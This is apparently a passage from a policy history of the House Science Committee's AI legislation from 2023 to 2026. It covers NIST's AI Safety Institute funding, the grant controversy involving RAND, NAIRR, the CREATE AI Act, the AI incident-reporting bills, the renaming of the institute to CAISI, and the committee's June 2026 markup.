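It did not give NIST the money for the work. Chowdhury, one of the June witnesses, called the institute "an unfunded mandate" in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion for all its work, which ranged from fingerprints to quantum science. It needed outside researchers and had to decide how to choose them.

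### The letter about outside research

On 2 November, NIST officials told committee staff that they intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups without a competition or public notice, according to Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokeswoman, in Politico's report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said members grew more concerned when NIST failed to mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November and again at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

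Lucas and Lofgren wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, on 14 December. Both parties' leaders on the two subcommittees that had held the October hearing also signed the letter: Obernolte, Collins, Haley Stevens of Michigan and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. They asked for a briefing on how NIST would award the money.

The members also doubted the quality of the research NIST might fund. They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from experts. Researchers disagreed about what AI safety covered and how to define its terms, as Bender and Watney had just shown. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quoted a warning that it could take years to develop good tests for successive language models. Members feared NIST would pay for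 invalid tests, or for results that companies would keep secret, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

The members did not name the two groups. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company both told Politico anonymously that one was RAND. Matheny ran RAND. The members had cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity in a footnote as an example of work without academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that they meant RAND. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership with NIST.

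Politico's sources said the committee was also uneasy about RAND's funding. That year RAND had received over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give priority to preventing catastrophes, including ones AI might cause. Critics told Politico that people in the movement exaggerated those dangers.

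The members were right about competition. RAND staff had contributed to the executive order, and NIST was now reportedly planning to pay RAND for work that followed from it. RAND may have been the best choice, but without an open competition nobody outside NIST could tell. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded documents from Matheny about RAND's part in the order. Cruz wrote that RAND had described its role as making initial recommendations, while Politico had reported that its staff supplied substantial written drafts. His letter was far more partisan than the House members' and mostly concerned an alleged plan to censor speech.

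The complaint about scientific quality was fair, but it applied to far more than RAND. Politico's policy specialist said that people who worked on existential risk had no benchmarks. Generative AI did have benchmarks, including a broad set from Stanford, but the committee's staff had pointed out in October that these were not standardised. A chatbot's political bias was also hard to measure. NIST could make open methods and outside review conditions of a grant, but it might be a long time before the field was mature enough to fund if maturity was a requirement.

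NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not discuss what its staff had said about RAND on 2 November. Chowdhury welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress was starting to see how much measurement mattered. In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's director and Tabassi its chief technology officer. Chowdhury told VentureBeat at the time that she knew nothing about any plans for research grants.

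Later that month Stevens and Obernolte asked House appropriators for an extra $10 million for the institute, and Lofgren signed their request (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). All three had signed the December letter, but they evidently did not object to the institute itself. With more money of its own, NIST would have needed outside groups less.

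## Science agencies, NIST and the AI bills, 2024 to 2026

Money also came up at the committee's next AI hearing, on 6 February 2024, but this time members were concerned with university scientists who could not afford the computers that AI research needs. Mike Collins chaired it with Brandon Williams, a New York Republican. The House Science Committee's *Joint Research & Technology and Energy Subcommittees Hearing* (2024) lists five witnesses:

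- Tess DeBlanc Knowles, who advised the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) on AI;
- Georgia Tourassi, who led computing research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee;
- Chaouki Abdallah, the head of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology;
- Louay Chamra, the dean of engineering at Oakland University in Michigan;
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

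### Sharing computers with universities

The 2020 Act had set up a task force to plan NAIRR, and the NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply with a project description. If reviewers accept it, the researchers get time on a computer that a federal agency or a company has contributed, rather than money to buy their own. The pilot also offers datasets, models and software.

The Energy Department contributed Summit, a 2018 supercomputer at Oak Ridge. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee, Williams said the department would keep Summit running longer so that NAIRR researchers could use it. After Summit, the department built Frontier and Aurora, which he called the world's only two exascale computers, able to do at least 10^18 operations a second.

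At that speed, a computer would need over three years to reach the 10^26 operations in Matheny's reporting threshold. AI developers use less precise arithmetic than most scientists do, which might cut the time to several months, but Oak Ridge would have had to turn away all other users. A researcher with a small share of an older machine could test an open model for bias or retrain it for a new task, but could not build a rival to GPT-4. Farshchi's idea of public machines designed for training large models was still a long way off.

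The Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Examines How Federal Science Agencies Can Harness Artificial Intelligence* describes the parties' different priorities. Republicans mostly wanted to know why federal investment was necessary, particularly for industry, and how to protect the government's AI resources from hackers and foreign agents. Democrats wanted to make sure that the benefits would not go only to a few companies. Haley Stevens and Jamaal Bowman, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees, both asked for more worker training. Members of both parties supported NAIRR.

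In response to the Republicans' question that September, Obernolte said people expected the next generation of models to cost over $1 billion to train. If universities could not keep up, he said, the country would lose research that other scientists could read and check. The committee's leaders had complained in their December letter to NIST that AI safety research lacked this kind of checking.

### NIST's request for $50 million

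Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, appeared before the full committee on 22 May 2024 to defend the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2025. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (Locascio, 2024), she asked for $1.5 billion, including $50 million for the AI Safety Institute and NIST's other work under Biden's executive order. The $50 million would pay for research on AI safety, places to test systems, better evaluation methods and guidance on managing risks.

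Locascio told members that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). She expected to meet every deadline in the executive order, but said it would be "very, very tough" to keep writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research without more money.

Congress had just cut NIST's budget by 10%, which Lofgren called "devastating" (Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024)). NIST had stopped hiring and let go some of its students and postdocs, including people who worked on standards for electric vehicles (Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024)). Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee now proposed a further 6% cut, and Locascio said she would have to consider losing staff.

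NIST's AI work also had to compete for money with building repairs. Water from leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and an outside study had found that about 63% of NIST's research facilities fell below federal building standards. Locascio requested $311.5 million for construction and repairs, over six times as much as for the AI work.

Lucas praised NIST's work on AI but called its resources "exceptionally thin". He feared that the new duties would distract NIST from its core programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Suzanne Bonamici and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked how NIST might scale back the institute if its funding stayed low.

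Valerie Foushee found the institute's scope and direction ambiguous and worried that it would concentrate on existential threats when people were already suffering "concrete tangible harms". Locascio promised that the institute would stick to "safety science", test large language models and work with other countries. This reassured on methods but didn't settle Foushee's question about which harms the institute would study, since safety science could cover either kind.

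### Eleven bills in September

On 11 September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. The meeting took about 90 minutes because Lucas and Lofgren had agreed on the bills and amendments beforehand. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript.

Lucas said the bills did not "impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Lofgren agreed that the committee was not regulating yet, but she thought some regulation might become necessary and that NIST's work should inform it. She also criticised state legislators for "rushing ahead".

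The committee approved two more bills on 25 September, one on reporting AI incidents and one on the Energy Department's AI work, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). Three of the eleven bills took up major proposals from the 2023 hearings: NAIRR, a permanent testing centre at NIST and incident reporting. The other eight were smaller, and several of them dealt with education, which Murdick had stressed in June 2023.

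| Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Small Business AI Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) | NIST guidance to help small businesses use AI |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 9194) | Research and voluntary standards for screening synthetic DNA and RNA |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 9211) | NSF grants for teaching schoolchildren about AI |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9215) | Fellowships and training for people who build or check AI systems |
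| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 9402) | Scholarships, and up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools |
| Expanding AI Voices Act (H.R. 9403) | Support for AI research at historically Black colleges and other under-resourced institutions |
| AI Development Practices Act (H.R. 9466) | Voluntary NIST guidance on how developers should describe their systems |
| Department of Energy AI Act (H.R. 9671) | AI work at the Energy Department |

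### The CREATE AI Act

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) in July 2023, a month after Farshchi urged Congress to fund NAIRR. The pilot could run without the bill, but Lofgren said the NSF needed clear authority to turn it into a full-scale service. The bill would have put a steering committee in charge, chaired by the director of OSTP, the White House science office, and created an office to run the programme (Tech Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023)). An organisation outside the government would have helped manage the computers and data. The bill also dealt with research security and set standards for sharing models and training data.

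Lofgren offered a new version of the whole bill, which gave the NSF more flexibility and encouraged it to find partners outside the government. Bonamici added technical corrections that OSTP had asked for. Nobody spoke against the bill.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the bill's supporters. Members had presented NAIRR as a way to stop a handful of large companies from dominating AI research, but those that endorsed it probably had little to fear from it. NAIRR would train people the companies might later hire, and it was unlikely to give a university enough computing power to compete with their best models.

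### A legal basis for the testing centre

Because the Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute without legislation, a later administration could close it without going through Congress. Obernolte and Lieu's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497; U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have required NIST to have a centre for testing AI if Congress funded it. The centre would have been allowed to measure what AI systems could do, develop red-teaming methods and help write voluntary standards. The bill would also have required research on risks "across several timescales", which could cover both the harms that worried Foushee and more distant ones.

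Matheny had wanted the government to make developers test their largest models. The bill would not have required any company to test anything or give NIST any data. It would also have barred federal, state and local agencies from using what a company shared with NIST to regulate that company.

Suppose a developer told the centre that its new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The centre could study the problem and suggest a fix. If the developer released the model anyway, a regulator that wanted to step in would need to find evidence elsewhere. There was a case for this protection, because without it the developer might never have told the centre. But it left the government relying on the company's goodwill even when the risk was serious.

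The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) shows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported the bill. So did Scale AI, where Kratsios worked when he testified, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded. Companies had little reason to object to a centre that had no power over them, but their support was useful because the centre would need access to their models.

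Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labour organisations to the groups that would work with the centre, and Stevens added privacy to its subjects. The committee accepted both amendments by voice vote. The arguments were about the centre's name and budget.

The bill renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lofgren said the change was unnecessary and could confuse people at home and abroad, and that the bill "significantly underfunds" NIST's work. Stevens pointed out that Britain had put over $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million, while this bill authorised $10 million. She offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it to avoid delaying the bill.

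Lucas replied that an open-ended authorisation would be a "blank check". He said $10 million a year was more than enough for now and double the $5 million that NIST had spent on all its AI work in fiscal 2024. The $5 million figure is hard to reconcile with Locascio's testimony in May that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute alone. The draft bill authorised $10 million for fiscal 2025 only, although the centre was supposed to last six years. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate that December, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), likewise lists a single sum of $10 million.

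Lucas was right to want a limit, but his figure was inconsistent with his warning in May. If the centre ran short, NIST would have to neglect some of its new duties or take staff and money from the core programmes he wanted to protect.

### Reporting AI incidents

Deborah Ross, who had asked Matheny about cybersecurity in June 2023, introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) on 20 September 2024 with Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The committee approved it by voice vote five days later.

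NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. The entry for a web browser flaw, for example, lists the affected versions and the flaw's severity, so users know what to update. Flaws in AI models are harder to catalogue. A prompt that gets around a chatbot's rules may work on several companies' models but only some of the time, and there may be no simple update that blocks it.

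The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) directed NIST to update the database to cover AI vulnerabilities and to study the need for voluntary reporting of AI security and safety incidents. Murdick had asked for both voluntary and mandatory reporting in 2023, so the bill was a cautious first step. A voluntary system will miss some of the worst incidents, because a company has little reason to publicise a failure that nobody else has noticed.

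Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor. Open States' page for the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no action after the committee's vote.

### New names and a new Congress

None of the eleven bills became law before the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so their sponsors had to start again. The Senate Commerce Committee had reported its own version of the CREATE AI Act only on 17 December 2024, according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2023). On the same day, a House task force on AI under Obernolte and Lieu published a report with 89 recommendations. It favoured regulating AI sector by sector and in small steps, an approach much closer to what Delangue and Kratsios had told the committee than to Matheny's plan for mandatory tests.

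The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lofgren had said of the earlier proposal that a new name need not change the mission, and CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies. It would pay more attention to national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to AI systems from other countries.

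Kratsios returned to the committee on 14 January 2026, now as Trump's science director. In 2023 he had told members to override state AI laws. A month before Kratsios returned, Trump had ordered him and another adviser to draft a federal law that would do so.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broad AI bill that would override many state laws, set safety rules for frontier models and give CAISI and NAIRR a legal basis (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Combining popular and disputed proposals might win the bill votes, but it could also delay NAIRR until lawmakers agree on whether to override state laws. Obernolte also kept separate bills for CAISI and NAIRR.

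### The markup of June 2026

The committee voted on those separate bills on 25 June 2026, under Brian Babin. It approved ten bills that day, including new versions of six from 2024. The CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte and Beyer had reintroduced in March 2025, passed 29–0.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a legal basis, also passed 29–0. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials. Members added several tasks by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee. Foushee added research on interpretability, which Watney in 2023 had wanted the government to fund. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added tracking of progress in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

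The bill authorised $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte had sponsored a bill with $10 million in 2024, but he called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre had to do and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Babin also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill, and Obernolte withdrew the amendment.

Stevens had done the same thing two years earlier. By 2026 a leading Republican on AI was making her argument, but Congress had not given the centre much more money. Roll Call reported that it received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount Stevens had complained about for 2024. Even with a $100 million authorisation, appropriators would have decided how much the centre received.

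Ross's new bill on incidents, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would require NIST to set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws, in consultation with the government's cybersecurity agency. Her first bill would only have required NIST to study whether such a database was needed. The new bill also passed 29–0.

The near-unanimous votes obscured some disagreement at the meeting. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the data centre bill so that NIST would study how data centres' energy and water use affected nearby communities. She said she did not offer the amendment because the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not expect the committee to consider every idea.

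Two proposals that had passed easily under Lucas failed in recorded votes. One, from Foushee, would have written the NSF's programme for under-resourced universities into law. Lucas had co-sponsored it as a bill in 2024. The other would have allowed up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools.

In early September 2026, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the June vote as the bill's latest action. Later that month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). Any June bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, as the 2024 versions did.
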